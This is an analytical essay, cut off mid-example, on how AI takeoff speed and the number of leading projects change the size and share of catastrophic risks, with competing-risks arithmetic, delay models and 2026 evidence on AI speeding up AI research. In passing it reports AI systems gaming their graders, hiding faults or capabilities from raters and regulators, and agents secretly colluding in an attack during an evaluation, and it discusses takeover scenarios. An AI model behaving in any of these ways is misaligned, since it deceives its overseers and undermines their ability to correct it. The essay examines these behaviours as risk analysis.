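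Models from different developers can also fail together if their training is similar. Most of them may then share a blind spot, and a single unusual event could expose it everywhere on the same day.

Shared flaws can greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose ten AI systems help run a country. Each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis, and the country can cope unless at least six fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is about 0.015 percent. If half of each system's 10 percent comes from a flaw they all share, the chance is 5 percent, more than 300 times as high. Testing each system separately would give the same 10 percent in both cases, and counting the companies that built them wouldn't reveal the difference either.

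## Separating a risk's share from its size

A slow takeoff with many leading projects gives misuse, war and gradual loss of control more room, so misalignment makes up less of the total risk. People often conclude that misalignment itself has become less likely. That doesn't follow, as three lines of invented numbers show:

| | Misalignment | All other sources | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
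| Fast takeoff | 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Slow takeoff, version A | 12% | 12% | 24% | 50% |
| Slow takeoff, version B | 22% | 22% | 44% | 50% |

Misalignment's share of total risk falls from 80 to 50 percent in both versions, but the size of the misalignment risk falls by two fifths in version A and rises by a tenth in version B. Total risk is therefore slightly lower in version A than in the fast takeoff, and much higher in version B. A government choosing how fast to let AI develop should slightly prefer version A to the fast takeoff, and strongly prefer the fast takeoff to version B.

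The level of risk from a source is its share multiplied by the total risk. If the risk from misalignment starts at 20 percent and its share drops to half of the total, its level has fallen only if the new total is below 40 percent. Anyone who argues from shares therefore also has to say what happens to the total.

### When one disaster prevents another

The percentages in the table add up only if each is the chance that its source causes the first catastrophe. Otherwise, a future with a war followed by an AI takeover would count twice. Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call *competing risks*. They follow people until the first of several possible events occurs. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* explains that this first event prevents them from observing the others. For example, a woman who dies of another cause can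 no longer develop breast cancer.

Each source has a hazard, which is the rate at which it strikes if nothing has happened yet. The overall hazard is the sum of the separate ones, as *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* sets out. Suppose misalignment has a constant yearly hazard a, and everything else together has b. The chance that misalignment causes the first catastrophe within T years is then:

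a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b) × T))

The first part is misalignment's share of the total risk, which doesn't depend on T, and the second part is the total risk. A longer takeoff gives misuse and misalignment the same extra years in which to happen. The share changes only if the hazards change relative to each other, for example because the risk from misalignment depends more on how far AI advances than on how many years it takes.

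Competing risks can also make a falling level misleading. Suppose misalignment has a hazard of 2 percent a year for twenty years:

| Yearly hazard from other sources | Total risk | Misalignment's level | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 30% | 67% |
| 4% | 70% | 23% | 33% |

The level of misalignment risk is lower in the second row only because another catastrophe more often happens first. In any year that begins without a catastrophe, an AI takeover is just as likely as in the first row, so the lower level does not reflect progress on alignment.

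When the hazards aren't constant, their order matters too. Suppose misuse has a hazard of 3 percent a year for ten years, and misalignment then has the same hazard for another ten. Either one alone would carry a 26 percent risk. With both present, misuse still carries 26 percent, but misalignment carries only 19 percent, because in about a quarter of cases misuse has already caused a catastrophe. This assumes that a second catastrophe can't follow the first, although a war that killed a tenth of humanity might only delay AI.

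### Does a slow takeoff make misalignment less likely?

The main reason to think so is that problems would appear in weaker systems first. Some alignment researchers argue that in a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear in commercial products that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies pay far more people to fix them. Engineers would probably try simple versions of some alignment methods anyway, such as using today's model to help people judge the next one's answers.

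The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that this kind of help works best when each generation of AI is only a little better than the last.

Sceptics reply that companies will train their systems in ways that hide problems. Suppose a social network chooses posts to get more clicks, and users dislike the result. The company will switch to another measure. If the feed instead shows people only what they agree with, each user may be happy, though outsiders will still complain. But if the feed does harm that nobody notices or traces back to it, the company has no reason to change it. Training AI on human ratings creates a similar problem because it rewards the AI for hiding faults that the raters would mark down, so after years of such training, an unsafe AI could look safe.

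The optimists expect everyday users of these systems to notice that something is slightly wrong, and they think small disasters would make the danger even more obvious. The sceptics seem right that the faults most likely to survive are the ones customers can't see. But researchers can look for those faults even if customers never complain, and a slow takeoff gives them more time to do it. Extra time therefore helps much more if somebody uses it to search for hidden problems than if companies only respond to complaints.

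Fixes may also fail to carry over to stronger systems. A company could make a self-driving car behave well with a thousand separate patches, none of which would help align a more general AI. Hiring more researchers may not help enough either, since some work has to happen in sequence.

Many small steps can be riskier in total than one big one. Ten steps with a 2 percent risk each carry a combined risk of about 18 percent, more than a single leap with a 15 percent risk. People may also check each small step less carefully, especially if nothing went wrong with the earlier ones.

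### Gan's models of delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built several models that show what this disagreement depends on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The only catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of control, so the results concern the size of the risk from misalignment, not its share of total AI risk.

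At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up capability research.

The danger comes in two forms. *State hazard* comes from keeping a model of a given ability in use, so it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways that nobody expects. It depends on how far ability rises, however long that takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

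monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Going more slowly adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, but it lets safety knowledge build up before each step. Gan works out when a short pause is worthwhile if the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. The pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

Here m is the proportion by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazards, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for a month. At the start of Gan's example, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002. A month's pause therefore prevents about 0.12 of later hazard and adds 0.002. By month 16 of an 18-month takeoff, pausing does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent.

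These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave as an example, along with the 18 months. It also supposed that the risk might fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as a year's pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to fall that far. Because the model assumes the fall from 75 to 40 percent, that fall is not evidence that a pause would work.

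The model is more useful for showing what changes the answer. If the company also moves computing power from capability research to safety research during the year-long pause, the risk falls to 15 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) similarly finds that computing power given to safety removes 22 to 28 percent more hazard when it is taken from capability research than when it is taken from customers.

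If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In that case, a rule that leaves only 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes companies do their research with models from 21 months earlier raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

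Timing also depends on whether early safety work stays useful. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with alignment. In Gan's basic version, an early pause is better because its results protect every later model. Starting the pause at month nine becomes best if safety research grows three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only about three more percentage points than pausing immediately.

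All of this concerns companies that slow down on purpose. It doesn't show whether a takeoff that is slow for technical reasons is safer, because when Gan reruns the model with a 36-month takeoff, he keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent. A simplified version of his equation can compare the two. Suppose ability rises steadily over T months, state hazard is h a month at every level, step hazard adds up to k, and safety research lowers the hazard at a rate of g a month. The total hazard is then:

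(h + k/T) × (1 − e^(−gT))/g

With h at 0.01 and k at 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is:

| Monthly fall in hazard from safety research | Two-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 67% |
| 2% | 40% | 47% |
| 5% | 39% | 29% |
| 10% | 38% | 17% |

The slow takeoff is safer only if safety research lowers the hazard by more than about 3 percent a month. Nobody has measured how fast research lowers it, so people who agree about takeoff speed can reasonably disagree about whether a slow takeoff makes misalignment less likely.

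The 2 percent row also shows how the error about shares can arise. If other dangers add a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a month, misalignment's share falls from 98 percent in the two-month takeoff to 70 percent in the five-year one, even though its level rises from 40 to 43 percent.

### How competition changes the result

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between companies. Each company is more likely to win a commercial prize if it finishes early, but considers only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone.

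| | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% of computing power | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan again chose the strength of the competition to produce the row for three racing companies, so that row is an input. The other rows show how the result changes from that baseline. The common rule is the research share that would be best for the companies as a group.

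If this is roughly right, many close rivals make takeoff faster, whereas the simple mapping pairs many projects with slow progress. Competition also makes safety measures less effective. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk with three racing companies would fall only to 54 percent, because they would also race harder.

The effect of adding companies depends on how Gan sets up the comparison. Each new company brings its own full supply of computing power, and the total hazard stays the same if all companies choose the same research share. If each company instead adds its own hazard, competition doesn't necessarily make every company devote more to capability research, but the total risk still rises in his examples with up to five companies. When the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the reduction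 is much smaller in percentage points.

Slowing one country also differs from slowing takeoff everywhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. A monthly limit on risk, or a rule that makes the leader do its research with older models, lowers the leader's risk but raises the world's risk. Both policies slow the leader late in takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is already highly capable.

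### Where extra work helps most

A source's share and level don't show where more work would do the most good. Suppose the level is 22 percent for misalignment and 10 percent for misuse. If another ten million dollars could lower misalignment by 0.1 percentage points or misuse by 0.5, the money should go to reducing misuse, even though misalignment is the larger risk.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew a similar distinction for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, when they recommended pushing for a slow takeoff but aiming safety research at a fast one. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also bring in hundreds of times as much work, so an extra researcher today would make little difference to the total. In a fast takeoff, work done beforehand would be a much larger share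 of all the safety work ever done.

Suppose every doubling of safety work lowers the risk by the same amount, so the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. If people do 1,000 researcher-years of work in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one, an extra researcher-year is worth 100 times as much in the fast case. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has only a 10 percent chance should still expect an extra researcher-year spent preparing for it to do about 11 times as much good as one spent preparing for a slow takeoff.

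That conclusion fails if alignment is hopeless in a fast takeoff. If there is only a 5 percent chance that preparation could make any difference in a fast takeoff, but it would certainly help in a slow one, then preparing for the slow one does nearly twice as much good. A reader raised this problem with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument. One reply was that it called for only a modest adjustment, because nobody had robust arguments about how hard alignment was.

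Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, since the strategy could affect takeoff speed. For instance, AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, and they thought this might be a reason to prefer this kind of AI.

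*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* examines a more controversial way to get a slow takeoff, which it attributes to OpenAI. If companies build powerful AI sooner, less unused computing power piles up, so a later discovery is less likely to cause a sudden jump, but takeoff also starts earlier. One reader guessed that waiting gains about six months now and loses three during takeoff. If so, going faster is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much as a month now. A third objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries could lose time now without gaining any later.

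## Reading the record since 2020 for speed and polarity

AI's recent progress offers some evidence about whether takeoff will be fast or slow. An observation favours a fast takeoff only if it was more likely given a fast takeoff than a slow one. Suppose someone starts with even odds and thinks five years of smooth progress had a 70 percent chance of happening if takeoff will be fast and a 90 percent chance if it will be slow. The first figure is high because most stories of a fast takeoff also begin gradually. Seeing smooth progress lowers their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 50 to 44 percent. If they next learn that AI research is going twice as fast, and they gave this a 40 percent chance if takeoff will be fast and a 10 percent chance if it will be slow, their estimate rises to 76 percent.

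### How the 2008 predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate began, scores the two men's predictions in much the same way. It gives each point to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Yudkowsky's side of the question | Who did better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, is a dead end | Yudkowsky | Modern AI has no need of it |
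| AI will arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly | Emulation looks as distant as in 2008, but both men were very unsure of dates |
| AI systems can't easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another |
| Improvements to one project won't help others much | Hanson | Better network designs help with speech, images and text alike |
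| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | Bigger computers drove most progress after 2012 |
| Human knowledge matters little if the design is right | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but language models need vast amounts of human text |

Hanson comes out slightly ahead. Two commenters disputed the third row, since language models can't read one another's internal representations and developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Their objection matters less than it seems for estimating how far behind a rival is, because distillation lets a follower gain much of a model's ability without access to its internal representations.

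The row on computing power is the most informative about takeoff. The computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, growing about 65,000-fold. That makes a leap from obscurity to dominance much less likely. A takeoff could have started in anyone's basement without warning if, as Yudkowsky once guessed, a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The growth in computing power doesn't imply that there will be many leading projects, because few organisations can afford so much of it.

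One commenter would have postponed judgement on most of these questions, because Yudkowsky expected a great deal to change by the time of an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, since the score reflects how people built AI while they were doing the research themselves, and Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens afterwards.

### The 2021 exchange and Davidson's 2023 forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the same question in late 2021. Christiano expected gradual progress because anyone who can build a useful machine could usually have built a slightly worse one earlier. He thought this applied to self-improvement too, so an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is very good at it. Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. His examples were the Wright brothers, who didn't succeed by enlarging an earlier aeroplane, and the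 first atomic bomb, which wasn't preceded by a slightly worse one.

They argued at length about chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky again used as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could greatly improve it. AI companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should leave fewer such improvements undiscovered. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* found this convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

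The same essay explains what each forecast implied for people choosing what to work on. Someone who expected a fast takeoff should prepare technical alignment methods beforehand. Someone who expected a slow one should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on learning to steer governments and companies.

The next few years went roughly as Christiano expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. Christiano's test is still unresolved because world output has not yet doubled within either four years or one. Yudkowsky had also argued that this test might miss the danger, because regulators could keep useful AI out of the economy and a misaligned AI could hide how capable it was.

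Davidson's 2023 forecast put numbers on the gradual view. His model assumes that AI takes over tasks gradually as effective compute grows. His central estimates were that going from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks would take eight years without AI's help and five with it, which implies that AI would make progress 1.6 times as fast on average. Nobody could check such a figure in 2021 or 2023, but by late 2026 people were trying to.

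### Whether steady progress moved attention to other risks

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and described gradual loss of control in 2019, the same year Bostrom published his paper on widely available weapons. GPT-3, which set off the recent run of large language models, came out in 2020. Steady progress at several companies since then may have won these ideas more readers, but it can't have produced them. These dates don't fit well with the common account that people turned to misuse and structural risk after this progress made a sudden takeover by one system seem less likely.

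Company safety frameworks give misuse a large place. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* observes that many of them cover catastrophic hacking and weapons of mass destruction. But they have always covered other risks too. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also tracked how well models could act on their own, and the 2025 version tracks AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The frameworks hardly cover war and gradual loss of control, probably because companies tie their safeguards to what a single model can do, and no test of a single model measures either risk.

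The release of chatbots explains the interest in misuse at least as well as forecasts of takeoff do. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks within about 13 months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Once millions of people could use a capable model, its developer had to decide what to do when somebody asked for help with a weapon, regardless of how fast it expected later progress to be.

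Research agendas don't show a clear move away from misalignment either. In their 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues assume smooth progress but still concentrate on both misalignment and misuse. If belief in smooth progress pushed misalignment aside, their paper should be a good place to see it.

Barak thinks a takeover by an AI that secretly works towards its own goals is less likely than he would have thought a few years ago. His main evidence is that current models take shortcuts on a task, or break common-sense limits to finish it, but don't generally pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment". This is evidence about alignment, and would be just as strong if progress had come in leaps. Smooth progress also matters to him, but less. He finds a series of gradually stronger systems more realistic than a sudden jump, and expects such a series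 to give some warning.

The record since 2020 seems to have changed which AI risks get attention, but what models did and who could use them probably mattered more than how steadily the models improved. The evidence is thin because few authors explain why their priorities changed.

### Evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

The evaluator METR has tracked AI progress for years with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Greenblatt's figures from 2025 show how much faster that is than before:

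| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | About 110 days | 10 times |

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

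Time horizons measure what models can do, so they are only indirect evidence about the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that pace directly. A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

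*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much researchers' effective labour must have risen for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms alone cause the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast, and she used a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows only with the square root of effective labour, so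 that labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, so she raised her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

AI's help looks enormous in her calculation, but a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress, which shows how much experiments hold research back. At that pace, a three-month lead equals only six months of progress at the earlier rate.

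Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers get more done also has a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs doubled, progress would double, and labour would account for 55 percent of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is below 50 percent. If that is right, further acceleration depends partly on buying chips, which takes longer than copying software.

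Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a separate reason for caution, based on revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate changed. Other measures of the whole AI industry can likewise show an acceleration when no single company is growing faster than before.

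### How much of the research AI now does

Companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern". The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.

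A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

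Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index that sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development") reports the results, which are based on about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task means that Claude did most of it from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. The main weakness is that Claude also studied the tasks and judged how automated they were.

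The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly such evidence can change a reading of the record. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a takeoff during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then used METR's report in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent.

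They now think a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Their methods give different dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
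| Keep only the runs of their main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The dates are also estimates of when takeoff might start, and a takeoff that starts in 2027 could still be slow. The forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly every task is more useful for judging how long takeoff would last. Lifland and colleagues give that AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which suggests they expect it soon after takeoff starts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks some people ignored what the companies were already telling them and are now overreacting to a few points on a graph.

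A 1.7-fold speed-up is also slightly more than the 1.6-fold average that Davidson's figures implied for the whole path to AGI. The two aren't strictly comparable, because his covers progress across the field and this one covers a single company. But if AI already helps this much while leading only a quarter of one company's research, his five years look too long.

Faster progress has brought some attention back to misalignment, as one would expect if steady progress had drawn it away. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down because they don't expect the companies to be able to align a superhuman researcher in time. Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

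But a faster forecast also raises concern about risks other than misalignment. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warns that automation could turn a workforce of thousands of AI researchers into the equivalent of millions and compress years of progress into months. The dangers it lists include loss of control, pandemics and cyberattacks that arrive before society can adapt, war over the mere prospect of a decisive lead, and the erosion of checks on whoever has one. Almost every source of risk on that list gets worse, so the list gives little guidance about each one's share of the total.

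### Why a smooth record says little about what follows

A steady rise in how much research AI does can produce a sudden rise in speed. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − f):

| Share of work that AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

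If the automated share of research rises by ten percentage points every six months, the first few years would not look like an explosion. Going from 50 to 60 percent speeds research up by a quarter, but going from 80 to 90 percent doubles its speed, and the next step removes the human bottleneck.

The need to run experiments would lessen this effect. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundredfold gain in labour would produce only ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, unless computing power grows too.

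The choice of measure can also make large changes harder to foresee. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it when its IQ rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it rises from 66 to 200, even though the IQ triples both times.

Past data provide some evidence about whether self-improvement would accelerate, but not enough to settle the question. In the model that Shah and colleagues use, self-improvement accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, and the estimate they cite for computer chess has a 95 percent range of about 0.54 to 1.12. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly concludes that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. It adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies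 choose to release.

The record is also a poor guide to polarity. The leading companies have stayed within weeks of one another during years when people did the research and companies sold access to their models. Both conditions could end as AI takes over the research. If one company moves at twice the old pace while a rival stays at the old one, its lead grows each month by what used to be a month's progress. OpenAI's figures suggest that Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too, but METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. We would learn more about polarity from comparable measurements at several companies than from another year of public test scores.

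### Christiano's and Barak's readings

In November 2026, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also said in an interview that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano was the leading defender of gradual takeoff in 2021, so his warning counts against the view that gradual progress makes misalignment a minor concern.

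In July 2026, Barak guessed that if AI turned out badly, the cause would be a combination of failures. He compared this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In one example, people blame AI for job losses, and data centre construction slows. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that falls short of catastrophe, and the American government stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The best systems now serve only AI research and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually, one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

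This scenario begins with many companies selling similar products and ends with two secret programmes run by groups that fear each other. Polarity changes halfway through, partly because of a measure meant to reduce misuse. A ranking of risks that assumes a fixed number of leading projects can't represent this kind of future.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano is talking about how likely a takeover is, and Barak about what share of bad outcomes would have a single cause. Someone could put the chance of a catastrophe at 50 percent, with 25 points from mixed causes, 20 from an AI takeover and 5 from everything else. They would agree with Christiano that the risk of takeover is high and with Barak that a bad outcome would most likely have no single cause. Christiano and Barak do still disagree about how high the risk is, since Barak expects that AI will more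 likely than not turn out very well.

Their disagreement seems to come mainly from what they expect training to produce. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Barak accepts that models do this but thinks the gaming stays tied to the task, which lets people use one model to monitor another. The July attack fits either view. OpenAI's agents secretly worked together, but they did so during an evaluation they had been told to complete.

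Barak also describes what would prove him wrong. As each AI helps to build the next, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, because staying constant would be a remarkable coincidence. If it shrinks by 5 percent in each generation, it falls to about a thirteenth of its original level after 50 generations. If it grows by 5 percent, it rises more than elevenfold. Fifty generations would take about a year if a new one came every week, and more than eight years if one came every two months. A takeoff forecast can therefore be used to estimate how long people would have to notice the trend, but not which way the trend will go.

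## Calculating risk shares from a takeoff forecast

To get a ranking of risks from a takeoff forecast, someone has to combine it with estimates of how dangerous each source would be in each kind of takeoff. The arithmetic takes five steps:

1. Choose takeoff scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility.
2. Give each scenario a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.
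3. Within each scenario, estimate each source's level, here the chance that it causes the first catastrophe.
4. Multiply each level by the probability of its scenario, and add up the results for each source.
5. Divide each source's result by the total for all sources to get its share.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tool that does most of this calculation. Users split the future into branches, such as worlds where most of the danger comes from a single AI and worlds where it comes from several. They give each branch a probability and a chance of catastrophe, and the tool multiplies the two numbers for each branch and adds the results. One commenter complained that the tool leaves out whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

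The second post in the series, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, explains that the branches at each level must be mutually exclusive and their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. It counts a world as multipolar if no single AI system affects the chance of catastrophe more than all the others combined. That definition is awkward for ranking risks because it sorts worlds by where the danger comes from, which is part of what the ranking is meant to establish. It is safer to define scenarios by facts someone could check before any catastrophe, such as how long takeoff lasted and how far ahead the leader was.

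Those two facts also need separate estimates. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes a "concentrated take-off", in which one actor has much more powerful AI than anyone else, from an intelligence explosion, which could happen at several projects at once. He notes that some people assume misaligned AI is an existential risk only if takeoff is dramatic in one of these ways. Someone who assumes this will put the risk from misalignment close to zero in every slow scenario, and the calculation will then appear to confirm that misalignment matters only if takeoff is fast.

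### Finding the scenario probabilities

Published forecasts usually cover speed but not polarity. *My AI Opinions* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates the time from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year, 50 percent for less than four years, and 75 percent for less than ten.

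This example counts any takeoff under a year as fast and assumes that one project ends up far ahead in 60 percent of fast takeoffs and 20 percent of slower ones. The four scenarios then have probabilities of 15 percent for fast with one leader, 10 percent for fast with several, 15 percent for slower with one leader and 60 percent for slower with several. The speed probabilities come from Alexander, but the 60 and 20 percent figures are invented, and they affect the ranking just as much.

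Davidson's older forecast, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, also gives a 25 percent chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year. The match is a coincidence, because the two forecasts cover different periods. Davidson's period runs from when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them, which is roughly where Alexander starts counting. Averaging the two forecasts therefore wouldn't give a sensible estimate of how long Alexander's period will last.

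### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show the chance, in percent, that each source causes a catastrophe in each scenario:

| | Misalignment | Small-group seizure of power | Misuse and war | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one leader | 20 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast, several leaders | 18 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Slow, many leaders | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

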